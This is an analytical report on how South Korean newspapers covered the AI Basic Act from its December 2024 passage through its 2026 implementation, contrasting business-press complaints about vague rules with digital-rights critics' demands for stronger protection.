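# South Korean press coverage of the AI Basic Act, 2024 to 2026

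## The law and how its passage was reported in December 2024

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and some translators prefer "AI Framework Act". The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act gives the government a legal basis for supporting the AI industry and places duties on companies that develop AI or sell products built on it.

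Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during a constitutional crisis, and the first coverage of the law appeared that month. On 3 December President Yoon Suk-yeol had declared martial law, for the first time in 45 years according to *Republic of Korea* (2024), a chronology by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. Lawmakers voted the decree down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 27 December, the day after passing the Act, they also impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo.

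### What the Act contains

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) finds that the Act has more provisions that help the AI industry than provisions that regulate it. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the government in 2021 against copying the European Union's approach, so he has no motive to play down the regulatory part. The Act's official English index supports his finding (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). Articles 13 to 25 cover research, standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled workers, AI clusters and data centres. Article 6 requires the Minister of Science and ICT to draw up a national AI plan every three years. Articles 7 and 12 give the president's National AI Committee and an AI Safety Institute a legal basis. The later index (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026) shows that amendments up to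 January 2026 added more support, including help with the cost of using AI services, and did not change the headings of the duties.

The duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products or services built on it. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law does not assign separate duties to these two groups.

Article 31 sets out a three-part transparency duty. An operator whose product runs on generative AI or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. An operator that provides generative AI must mark the output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, image or video that is hard to tell from the real thing, the operator must make its origin clearly recognisable to users, though for artistic works the notice may take a form that does not spoil the work. Park regards the overlap between the second and third parts as a drafting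 error. The labelling rule was timely. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Andrews notes that police were halfway through a seven-month crackdown on explicit deepfakes. But the Act does not bind end users, and Park points out that they make most deepfakes.

An AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the areas listed in Article 2. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists these areas as energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, judgments about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport,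 decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add further areas by presidential decree. Under Article 33, an operator checks for itself whether its system qualifies and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it does qualify, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as the technology allows, user protection, human oversight and records of all this. Article 35 is softer, requiring only that operators "shall endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand.

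Article 32 covers high-performance AI, meaning any system trained with more computing power than a threshold the statute leaves to the decree. The operator must identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a way to monitor and handle accidents, and report the results to the ministry. The decree later set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, which no Korean model reaches, according to Park.

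Article 43 caps the administrative fine at 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists three breaches that trigger it: failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative (a duty of large foreign operators under Article 36), and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. BKL, a Korean law firm, lists the same three. Any other breach leads to a fine only if the company disobeys such an order. According to Shin & Kim, another law firm, a company that leaves its AI output unlabelled first receives a corrective order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign investors, describes the same sequence for the high-impact duties. A firm that sells hiring software without a risk management plan would therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed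 the ministry's order.

Unlike the European law, the Act does not ban any use of AI outright. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used exclusively for defence or national security, with the details to be set by decree. In December 2024, this exemption was more controversial in parliament than the fines were.

### The outlets, and a study of how two of them cover AI

South Korea's national dailies have well-known political leanings. *Framing the Pandemic*, a study of partisan bias in the country's Covid-19 coverage, places the Chosun Ilbo, JoongAng Ilbo and Dong-A Ilbo on the conservative side and the Hankyoreh and Kyunghyang Shinmun on the progressive side. The country also has a large business press, which includes economic dailies such as Financial News, Asia Business Daily, Edaily and Money Today, and technology trade papers such as ETNews. These papers follow ministries and companies closely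 and report on bills at stages that a general daily might skip. Yonhap, the national news agency, supplies other outlets with copy and photographs. Park describes three of the four main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and EBS, as state-owned; the fourth, SBS, is commercial. The Korea Times and the Korea Herald publish in English.

The conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh framed AI differently, according to *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024). *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the method. Mikyung Chang, of Korea University, collected 684 articles published from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 30 June 2023, and dropped those with little or no bearing on AI, which left 584. Two trained coders independently sorted each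 article by its main value frame. The "development" frame stressed growth, technical progress and a better quality of life, while the "crisis" frame stressed risks, ethical concerns and harm. The Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, with articles on productivity, new business models and gains in health care and education. The Hankyoreh was more likely to use the crisis frame, and wrote about privacy, lost jobs, disinformation and the need for regulation.

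Chang's study does not show that conservative papers opposed the AI Basic Act or that progressive papers supported it. Its articles predate the Act by a year and a half, and they come from two papers that Chang chose because they stand at opposite ends of the political spectrum. The sample excludes the business press, which covered the bill step by step. The study's two frames also don't correspond to positions for and against the law. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of growth could welcome the law's support for data centres but dislike its duties, while someone who worries mainly about harm could find those duties too weak.

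### From martial law to the vote

Members of parliament first proposed a law of this kind in July 2020. A combined bill passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when that parliament's term ended in 2024. Members of the new parliament then introduced new bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note on the bill's passage, attributes five of the 19 bills that went into the final text to Yoon's People Power Party, twelve to the opposition and two to members of both camps.

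The science, technology and broadcasting committee, which merged the bills, was better known for its fights over the broadcasters. Park cites a June 2024 count by Edaily, which found eleven former journalists among the committee's twenty members and three people with a background in science or IT. Park also cites an August editorial in the Chosun Ilbo that called the committee a battlefield over broadcasting and asked parliament to create a separate committee for science and technology. But Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's note, reports that the members approved the merged AI bill unanimously on 26 November, which was one week before martial law.

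Business papers soon raised concerns about delays to legislation. On 5 December, Asia Business Daily's *'Dead Duck Black Hole' Economic Issues All Stop* listed measures that companies wanted and the crisis had blocked: bills on chip industry support, the power grid and nuclear waste, and several tax changes. The list did not include the AI bill, which the paper covered six days later. Yoo Sang-im, the Minister of Science and ICT, had called for its quick passage while speaking to reporters at a hotel in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024) used his appeal in its headline and reported that martial law had stalled the bill and that its passage, once expected within the year, was uncertain. Park records that Money Today also used the appeal in its headline, with the words "Must Pass It Quickly for the Motherland" addressed to the National Assembly.

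Yoo himself sounded calmer. He told the reporters that the procedures were almost complete and that he expected the bill to pass soon, once the judiciary committee had dealt with it. The urgency long predated the crisis. In May 2024, the news agency News1 ran a headline, which Park cites, with a warning from Yoo's predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, that the country would miss its chance unless parliament passed an AI law that month. Park argues that speed was the ministry's overriding aim throughout. Martial law gave the ministry a new reason to urge quick passage, and both papers reported it in the minister's words.

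The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews other committees' bills before the full chamber votes, took up the text on 17 December, three days after Yoon's impeachment. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* gives the fullest account. Kim Yong-min, of the opposition Democratic Party, attacked the defence exemption, saying that leaving its terms to a presidential decree amounted to "broadly excluding everything". He said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during what he called the insurrection two weeks earlier, and asked about AI, "couldn't it be used like this?" He also asked whether the government had thought of any safeguard, and proposed treating defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo answered twice that this was a basic law and that defence could have its own law later.

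Kim was right that the president would decide which systems were exempt, since the president issues the decree that defines them. In the exchange as the paper reported it, he did not claim that AI had done the tracking. But the article paraphrased the exemption as covering AI "developed or used" for defence or security purposes, omitting the word that narrows it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads Article 4 as exempting only systems that serve those purposes exclusively. On that reading, a tracking system that the police also used for ordinary crime would stay under the Act.

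Park Jun-tae, of the People Power Party, objected instead that Article 40, which lets the ministry investigate suspected violations, was not in the original bills and was added when they were merged. Companies later pressed the ministry about the same power. The committee also heard, but did not adopt, a culture ministry request that developers disclose lists of their training data. It then approved the bill. According to Park's translation of the minutes, the chairman argued that parliament should pass the law first and fix it by amendment, going forward for the time being "with the passenger doors open".

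On 26 December the full chamber passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Andrews quotes a privacy lawyer, Kyoungsic Min, who said soon afterwards that all parties supported the law and that there was "no controversial debate" about it. The margin makes his view understandable, but members of both main parties had objected to specific articles at the hearing on 17 December. They voted for the Act, though several of them expected its text to change.

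### What filled the news on 26 and 27 December

Asia Business Daily published at least two reports of the vote that day. One, *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*, put the law in the same headline as the repeal of a ten-year-old act on mobile phone subsidies, a change expected to make phones cheaper. It gave the vote count, described South Korea as the second to pass such a law, after the EU, and mentioned the national committee and the three-year plan. It gave about as much room to a separate bill on the status of AI textbooks in schools. The article did not mention that the AI Basic Act placed duties on companies.

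The second report, Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, covered the law's contents in more detail than the first. It followed, almost point by point, the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release from the day of the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) (roughly, "a new opening for the age of AI"). The release begins with the need for national competitiveness, then covers the plan, the committee and the safety institute, the support for industry, and the duties, and closes with Yoo's remark that the law was not the end but the beginning. The newspaper kept this order and used the remark in its headline. Its account of the articles is accurate but incomplete. It names duties of transparency and safety, and correctly presents the impact assessments as something the state supports rather than requires. It describes the government's support for industry in some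 detail but, like the release, does not mention fines. It also does not say which uses of AI count as high-impact.

Few people can have had much attention to spare for the AI Basic Act when it passed. In the same sitting, parliament voted on three new judges for the Constitutional Court, which had to decide whether to remove Yoon from office permanently. Three of the court's nine seats were empty, and removing him required six votes. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, said on television that he would not appoint anyone until the parties agreed on the names. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the opposition moved to impeach Han that day, and that most of Yoon's party boycotted the vote on the judges. Lawmakers who boycotted that vote joined a nearly unanimous one on the AI Act the same day, but such agreement was unlikely to get much coverage on a day dominated by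 political conflict.

Commentary focused on the conflict over Constitutional Court appointments. The Korea Times' *Nation's stability comes first* (2024), an editorial published on the afternoon of the vote, called on Han to appoint the judges promptly. The next morning, a member of Yoon's own party criticised Han on SBS Radio's political show for withholding the appointments, and Asia Business Daily's *Appointment of Constitutional Court Justice on Hold, Unreasonable* reported his remarks.

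The National Assembly impeached Han by 192 votes to 0 on the afternoon of 27 December while his allies refused to vote, the Associated Press reported in *South Korea's opposition-controlled National Assembly votes to impeach acting leader* (2024). Kim (2024), writing for the news site Break News in *국회, 한덕수 국무총리 탄핵안 가결..찬성 192표*, described members of the People Power Party crowding round the speaker's platform and shouting that the vote was void. They argued that impeaching an acting president required 200 votes, while the Democrats argued that 151 were enough because Han was still a prime minister. Shin (2024) stressed in the Korea Herald's *South Korea's political crisis deepens as parliament impeaches acting president* that no acting leader had faced impeachment before.

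One editorial, one radio programme and a handful of reports are too few to represent all the coverage of those two days, but they show the same pattern. The dispute over Han received editorial comment, studio discussion and descriptions of scenes in the chamber, while reports on the AI Basic Act gave its contents and the vote count. Abroad, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES mentioned the crisis in its headline about the law, Chiang and Wang's *South Korea passes AI Basic Act amid political turmoil*.

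### Promulgation and the talk of competition

Parliament sent the Act to the government on 10 January 2025. By then the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president, the third person to hold the president's powers in a month. He had fifteen days to promulgate or veto the law, and Andrews found no one who expected a veto. The government promulgated it on 21 January as Act No. 20676, six days after investigators arrested Yoon. These January dates explain why some English-language accounts, including CSET's introduction, mistakenly say that the law passed in January 2025.

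From the vote to the promulgation, the argument about the law came from the ministry and concerned South Korea's place among other countries. In a statement on 26 December, Yoo described international competition as cut-throat and called the Act a milestone on the way to becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. People in the field understood the other two to be the United States and China. Asia Business Daily repeated the case for national competitiveness, but its two reports of the vote did not name the two rivals or explore how a law with new duties would help South Korea catch them.

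The ministry's release named the United States as a model. It listed the Korean law alongside the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as proof that leading countries were writing rules for AI. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated its Act.

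## The business press's case that the rules were too vague and too early

On 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a lobby for online companies, published a paper disputing the ministry's claim that the AI Basic Act would make South Korea more competitive. Its title described the Act as a paradox, a promotion law that blocks industry. The Asia Business Daily summarised the paper argument by argument in *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The paper already contained much of what business newspapers printed against the law over the next year.

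The association's first complaint was that the Act sets no standard for a "significant impact" on life, safety or rights, so developers cannot tell at an early stage whether a product will count as high-impact. It argued that risk assessment, certification and prior evaluation would then slow launches in an industry where timing matters. It also objected that the ministry could open an investigation on the basis of a complaint alone, while little support was available. It warned that Korea was copying European restrictions while the United States and Japan gave companies more freedom, and it asked for prompt amendments.

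Some of these complaints overstated the law. Article 35 only creates a duty to try to carry out an impact assessment. Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암* ("the light and shade of an integrated approach"), written for the American technology think tank ITIF, class the certification article as soft law, even though they want parliament to remove much of the Act's regulatory part. The complaint about investigations was better founded. A lawmaker had brought up the ministry's investigative power in the judiciary committee, and Jeon (2025), in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a paper for the free-market institute CFE, asked that the ministry act only on reasonable suspicion backed by evidence.

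Business papers differed in how they read the law. Jeon compares two articles from the weeks after it passed. Asia Business Daily wrote that companies in medicine, finance, transport and energy expected to be hit directly. The Seoul Economic Daily found that the Act clearly leaned towards promoting industry, but told companies not to relax about their duties.

### The fight over the decree

The Act left so many details to the enforcement decree that the dispute soon shifted to the decree. According to Jeon, the government had announced that it would settle the details in the first half of 2025. But companies lobbied over the decree for eight months before the government published a draft on 8 September. By then, Yoon had lost office and Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party had become president.

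On 25 February the association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, spoke at a hearing of the parliamentary science committee. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* put a call for a grace period of two to three years in its headline. It also reported the argument that the government should phase the rules in and use the decree to define whom they covered. On 1 April Startup Alliance, which supports and campaigns for start-ups, published five demands for the decree, listed in the Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*. Three again concerned high-impact AI, labels and investigations. The other two concerned overlap with existing laws and the danger that a few institutions would monopolise AI inspection and certification.

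The September draft brought more objections. Kim and Omaar argued that labels are technically fragile and that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to risk. They asked for a transition period with warnings instead of fines. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby for global software companies, sent the ministry comments in October. It wrote again on 22 December, the last day of the formal consultation on the decree, which had opened in mid-November. It repeated its earlier concerns and discussed duties that it described as newly introduced (Business Software Alliance, 2025). If that description is right, the ministry was still adding duties within about two months of the start date.

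Reports in Asia Business Daily, Financial News and the Korea Times in December and January focused on the decree's lateness and did not compare its versions, so newspaper readers learned little about such changes. In The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025), an official of the internet association said that companies might not have enough time to prepare, and that start-ups would find this especially hard. Another industry official said some companies might have to change or suspend services abruptly after 22 January. The article did not name this official or any service at risk.

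The complaint about timing, though, was sound. The ministry released its guidelines the day before the law took effect, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*. The paper interviewed "Mr. A", who handled policy alone at a start-up raising its second major round of investment. Reading 420 pages of rules and guidelines left him almost no time for other work. He thought his company was relatively lucky, because many others had nobody for the task. Companies also had to rewrite user notices, work out which functions used AI and set up internal checks, which took developers' time as well as lawyers'.

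### What 101 start-ups told Startup Alliance

The 98% figure repeated throughout this coverage came from a survey of 101 AI start-ups that Startup Alliance published on 3 December 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported the results in *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. Only 2% said they had drawn up a plan and were preparing to comply. Of the rest, 48.5% did not know the law's details and had not prepared, and another 48.5% knew of the law but had taken insufficient measures.

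In a sample of this size, 2% is two companies and each of the larger groups is 49. The headline figure of 98% combines companies that had done nothing with companies that had perhaps done something, but not enough by their own judgement. It also reflects the ministry's lateness as well as the start-ups' neglect, because no company could have prepared fully by 3 December, when the consultation on the decree still had nearly three weeks to run.

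Startup Alliance also asked which provision restricted companies most. The most common answer was certification of reliability and safety (27.7%), followed by transparency about datasets (23.8%), the designation, registration and verification of high-risk AI (17.8%) and the labelling of generative AI output (15.8%). These answers fit the Act poorly. Kim and Omaar call the certification provisions soft law, and the Act has no register of high-risk systems. The labelling duty matches the statute most closely of the four, though the fewest respondents chose it.

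The survey is good evidence that start-ups were confused, which supports the charge of vagueness. When asked why a provision was a burden, they most often said its standards were unclear, and according to the survey's analysis, uncertainty troubled most of them more than the rules themselves. The survey is weak evidence of what compliance would cost them, and it does not show how many Korean start-ups were unprepared, because Asia Business Daily did not report how Startup Alliance chose the companies or when it questioned them.

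An earlier Startup Alliance study, Lee Ji-young's *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향* (2025), also had 101 respondents, surveyed online from 10 to 19 September through the business networking service Remember. The two sets of answers may come from the same companies, though the December coverage lacks the detail to confirm this. In September, 20.8% of the start-ups ranked regulatory reform first among the government's AI policies. When they could name three, investment and finance led with 62.4%, compared with 48.5% for regulatory reform.

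### Two editorials in Financial News

Financial News used the 98% figure in two editorials. Its *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (14 December 2025) argued that Korea was about to go first because the European Union, which had legislated earlier, had postponed the full application of its law by 16 months. At that point the postponement was still only a proposal, and the EU's bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025. According to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook for the news site iNews24, the EU eventually moved its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, but kept August 2026 for its transparency duties. The editorial's comparison therefore works for Korea's high-impact duties but is much weaker for labels, which the editorial discussed at greater length.

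The paper acknowledged that American technology companies had pressed the EU for the delay, but said the deeper reason was that European countries trailed the United States and China and could not risk falling further behind. It added that Japan relied on self-regulation, and that "many believe" this was why Korean AI start-ups were expanding there. The Korea Times attributed a similar belief to "industry watchers" on the same day. Neither article named or counted start-ups that had moved because of the Act.

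Financial News quoted the general part of the definition of high-impact AI, about significant effects on life or body, and called it open to interpretation. It left out the list of areas in Article 2, from which most companies outside those areas can see that the duties do not apply to them. The objection is strong for companies inside the areas. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, said in Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." He argued that the Act confuses high impact with high risk, and he wanted parliament to amend the definition.

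Hiring shows the difficulty. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, another lawyer's column for iNews24, Lee Keun-woo (2026) notes that the Act names "hiring, loan screening, etc.", wording loose enough to cover promotions and insurance underwriting. Under the ministry's guideline, whether the effect is significant depends on the severity and frequency of possible harm and how far a person really intervenes. In Lee's reading, software that corrects spelling in job applications merely assists the recruiter, while software that ranks the applicants in effect decides who fails. Many products, such as a tool that summarises applications, fall between the two. A start-up designing such a product in 2025 had the statute but no final guideline to work from.

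Financial News also worried that creators might work through the night and then see their work tagged "AI-generated" because they had used an AI tool. Creators themselves have no duty to label their work. Shin & Kim explained in a February 2026 note on the content industry that someone who merely uses AI output to make their own content, such as a video made with OpenAI's Sora, counts as a user and not as an AI business operator. But the company behind the tool must mark the tool's output, either visibly or in a form only machines can read, so creators' work could still carry a label they did not choose.

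Financial News' editorial of 18 January 2026, *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), was milder about the law itself. It called an institutional framework "a welcome step" and concentrated on enforcement. It dismissed the promised grace period on fines, arguing that a company that becomes known for breaking the law loses trust and struggles to stay in business whether or not it pays a fine. This is the best version of the argument that penalties deter investment, since a maximum fine of 30 million won would hardly do so alone, but the editorial cited no investor who had held back.

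The business press also argued that the law would restrict Korean companies while foreign ones avoided it. Financial News doubted that requiring foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative would make them accountable. That duty applies to companies with annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue above 10 billion won or more than a million users in Korea, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The duty is therefore more likely to cover the technology giants that worried the paper than smaller foreign services. Kim and Omaar object instead that the rule discriminates against foreign companies.

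Finally, the paper compared the AI Basic Act to the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, a workplace safety law. The government had promised time and guidance for that law too, the paper said, but companies still spent heavily on legal advice. Start-ups' visits to law firms in January suggest that the comparison was fair on costs. The penalties differ, however, because executives can be imprisoned under the safety law.

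Financial News wanted help for small companies and flexible enforcement, without "a fixed yardstick", but did not ask for another delay. Its request for flexibility is hard to reconcile with its complaint about vague criteria. Flexible enforcement can spare a struggling start-up, but other companies then find it harder to predict how officials will treat them.

### A conservative daily, and the people quoted

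The Korea JoongAng Daily, the English-language sister paper of the conservative JoongAng Ilbo, covered the same issues in a news report of late December 2025, *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), which also used the Startup Alliance survey. One interviewee told the paper that health care and education start-ups could easily fall into the high-impact category, and that companies would avoid legally risky areas from the planning stage. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance told Asia Business Daily that companies were instead treating their technology as high-impact in advance and developing it cautiously. Either reaction would do harm beyond any fines.

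While the law was still a bill, ChosunBiz, a business outlet linked to the conservative Chosun Ilbo, carried a harsher judgement from the law professor Sangchul Park. He told it that the bill classified most generative AI as high-impact, according to *Skepticism as South Korea tackles AI regulation*, an article by the technology vendor Hitachi Vantara. Under the Act as passed, generative AI is high-impact only if it meets the same test as any other system. In this small sample, the conservative outlets and the business press shared the same worries, but Financial News argued the case in its own name, while the Korea JoongAng Daily and ChosunBiz reported it through the people they interviewed.

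Seven news reports in Asia Business Daily, Financial News and the Korea Times, published between 31 December 2024 and January 2026, drew on a narrow range of sources. They quote industry associations, Startup Alliance, mostly unnamed company staff, one professor and one minister. They mention lawyers only as people start-ups were rushing to consult. None quotes a patient, a job applicant, a borrower or a consumer group.

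### The government's reply

The government rejected the premise that the Act was mainly a regulatory law. When parliament passed it, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said it would resolve "corporate uncertainty" and stimulate large-scale investment (quoted in Andrews). A year later, under a new president, the ministry still argued that knowing the rules would help companies plan and invest, and Financial News set out that argument fairly before disagreeing with it. The ministry could also point out that companies may develop and release AI without the government's prior approval, as Asia News Network's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* stresses.

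The ministry offered companies afraid of penalties a grace period of at least one year before imposing fines, and promised to keep investigations to a minimum. This was shorter than the two to three years in the February 2025 headline, and it was a different kind of relief. Lee Keun-woo points out that the government suspended the sanctions but not the duties, so a company can still break the law during the grace period even if it isn't punished. Startup Alliance had already said in December that postponing investigations or keeping fines small would not remove the risk. The IAPP article argues instead that the delays and exemptions had turned the law into "largely an empty shell".

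The ministry offered guidelines, a support desk and formal confirmation of whether a system is high-impact to address the vagueness. The five guidelines cover transparency, safety, the test for high-impact AI, the duties that apply to high-impact AI, and impact assessment. The desk gives free advice but does not rule on whether a system is high-impact. To get a ruling, a company must first review its own product and then apply to the ministry with a description of the product and an outline of its training data. Lee warns that a ruling can take considerable time and that companies should allow for this in their launch schedules.

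This addressed the complaint that nobody could tell what the law meant, though companies still had to make the first judgement themselves. Small companies also hesitated to use the support desk. One start-up representative told Asia Business Daily that having a support channel was quite different from sending the government internal documents. Others did use it, and 조 (2026) reported in the ETNews article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September 2026.

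The start-ups also had allies in the governing party. Hwang Jeong-a, a Democratic lawmaker, hosted a roundtable with Startup Alliance at the National Assembly on 6 January 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* covered it under a headline quoting the industry as "Still Not Ready". At a Startup Alliance debate shortly before the law took effect, Hwang warned that hasty regulation could hinder growth and compared it to loading sandbags onto novice athletes, according to Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era, Asking the Path of Korean-Style Basic Law'*.

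### The amendment of 30 December 2025

Parliament amended the Act three weeks before it took effect, but not in the way its critics had asked. The amendment merged nine bills by agreement between the parties. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* lists what it added: a legal basis for the reorganised presidential AI committee, AI research institutes, help for start-ups and AI professionals, and the supply of public data for training. State bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when buying goods or services, and the amendment protects them from liability for damage these purchases cause. Policymakers must consult disabled and elderly people, and the state may help people who cannot afford AI services.

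These measures partly addressed the internet association's complaint that the Act offered too little support, but did not address its other complaints. Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, wrote for the regulatory news service MLex that parliament had left the contentious regulatory and penalty provisions unchanged. Asia Business Daily's report did not mention this. It ended with a promise from the new science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, that the Act would be "a strong partner" for the AI industry.

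The support for start-ups, the purchasing rule and the aid with costs also came late. Parliament delayed them until six months after promulgation because they needed changes to the decree, so they took effect on 21 July 2026, half a year after the duties. Edaily (2026) reported that day, in *AI기본법 시행 반년*, that companies were still disputing the criteria for high-impact AI.

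## The case for stronger protection, and the newspapers' own demand

Other critics of the AI Basic Act make the opposite complaint, that it protects people too little. They focus on the patients, job applicants and borrowers missing from the business press's reports. Digital rights groups made this case in the most detail. Two of them, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, published it seven weeks after the vote in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

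The groups wanted a law soon. Oh Byung-il, the president of Jinbonet, wrote for APC, an international network of digital rights organisations, that employers, police and schools were already introducing AI without any regulation. He asked how job seekers could recognise bias in recruitment software, and who would guarantee that police cameras built to predict crime were not used to monitor citizens. Companies had been telling parliament that this was Korea's "golden time" for AI, and Oh replied that the country could also miss its golden opportunity to set up governance.

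The dispute went back to the bill that lapsed in May 2024, which contained the principle "permit first, regulate later". In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, advised parliament to delete that principle and add human rights impact assessments. The Act as passed omits the principle and contains a weak form of the assessment, so Chang and colleagues' claim that parliament completely ignored this advice is too strong as a description of the outcome. But the groups had reason to distrust the science ministry, which, according to Chang and colleagues, told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" civil society's objections. The groups then wrote their own bill, which a Democratic lawmaker, Kim Nam-geun, introduced as a petition on 3 December 2024. By then the science committee had approved the merged text.

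### Where the criticism appeared

Chang and colleagues also blame the press. They write that "major media outlets" agreed with the government and both main parties that the AI industry needed more support, but they name no outlet. The business press fits the description. It is less clear whether the progressive dailies do. Four searches for the Hankyoreh's coverage of the Act and one for the Kyunghyang Shinmun's found no article from either paper. These searches are too few to show that the papers neglected the law, and Chang and colleagues link to one Hankyoreh article in their account of the earlier bill. On 2 November 2026, the progressive news site Pressian published *내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?* ("Is AI the reason I failed?"), a guest article by Moon Geun-young (2026), who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee.

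Other outlets did report the criticism. Three months before the vote, The Korea Times (2024) mentioned civic groups' concern about too much emphasis on promoting the industry. Choonsik Yoo's MLex report *South Korea AI law proposals lack safety measures, civil society groups warn* (2024) covered a joint statement to parliament. The signatories had found that all 11 bills then before parliament mostly promoted the industry and lacked safety measures.

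Two business papers covered the draft enforcement decree very differently on 12 November 2025, when the ministry put it out for consultation. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* opened with the ministry's account, including its assurance that the draft reflected the opinions of industry, civic groups and experts. Hankyung (the Korea Economic Daily) paired "effectively unregulated" with "detrimental to competitiveness" in its headline. Its report, Sangeun Lee's *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025), was built around three criticisms that make up much of the human rights case: the narrow definition of high-impact AI, the lack of duties for organisations that use AI, and the delay to fines.

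### No banned uses

Oh told Hankyung that the EU bans facial recognition in public spaces, the exploitation of human vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the Korean Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever". He was right about the Korean law, but the European ban on facial recognition is narrower than he suggested, since it covers only live identification by the police and has exceptions.

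According to Chang and colleagues, the government replied that nobody outside the EU had legislated such bans and that they could hold back industrial development. Neither point addresses whether a school should be allowed to use cameras to read its pupils' emotions. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("the Act and its limits in social security"), Yang Seung-yub (2025) of the Korea Labor Institute considers the law's most important weakness to be its lack of an effective way to prevent AI from violating rights. Yang adds that the duty to notify users does little to make up for this, because a person who objects to the AI can only go without the service.

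Other Korean laws do prohibit some uses of AI. Seungmin Lee's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (2025), an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticises the Act for not addressing political and sexual deepfakes. But Lee also notes that parliament made viewing sexually explicit deepfakes a crime in September 2024, punishable by up to three years in prison, and that election law forbids election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. These bans cover harmful content but not the surveillance and emotion recognition that Oh had in mind.

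### Patients, applicants and borrowers

The Act defines "affected persons" as people whom an AI system's decisions affect, even if they never use it. Article 3 gives them a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Chang and colleagues welcome both provisions and the right to file complaints. They object that the Act does not set out the affected person's rights in detail or provide any remedy.

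The draft decree made this problem worse. Hankyung reported that under it, a hospital that diagnoses with AI, an employer that hires with it or a bank that assesses loans with it is only a "user" and owes nobody an explanation. The duties stay with the software's supplier, which the patient or applicant may never deal with. In Kim Seong-i's January 2026 interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* ("the rights of 'affected persons'"), Yeo-kyung Chang, the executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, called the exemption of such organisations the Act's biggest problem. Chang wants people to have the right to know when their data has been used to train an AI system, to opt out, and to receive an explanation of the algorithm. To support these rights, companies would have to keep records and regulators would conduct investigations.

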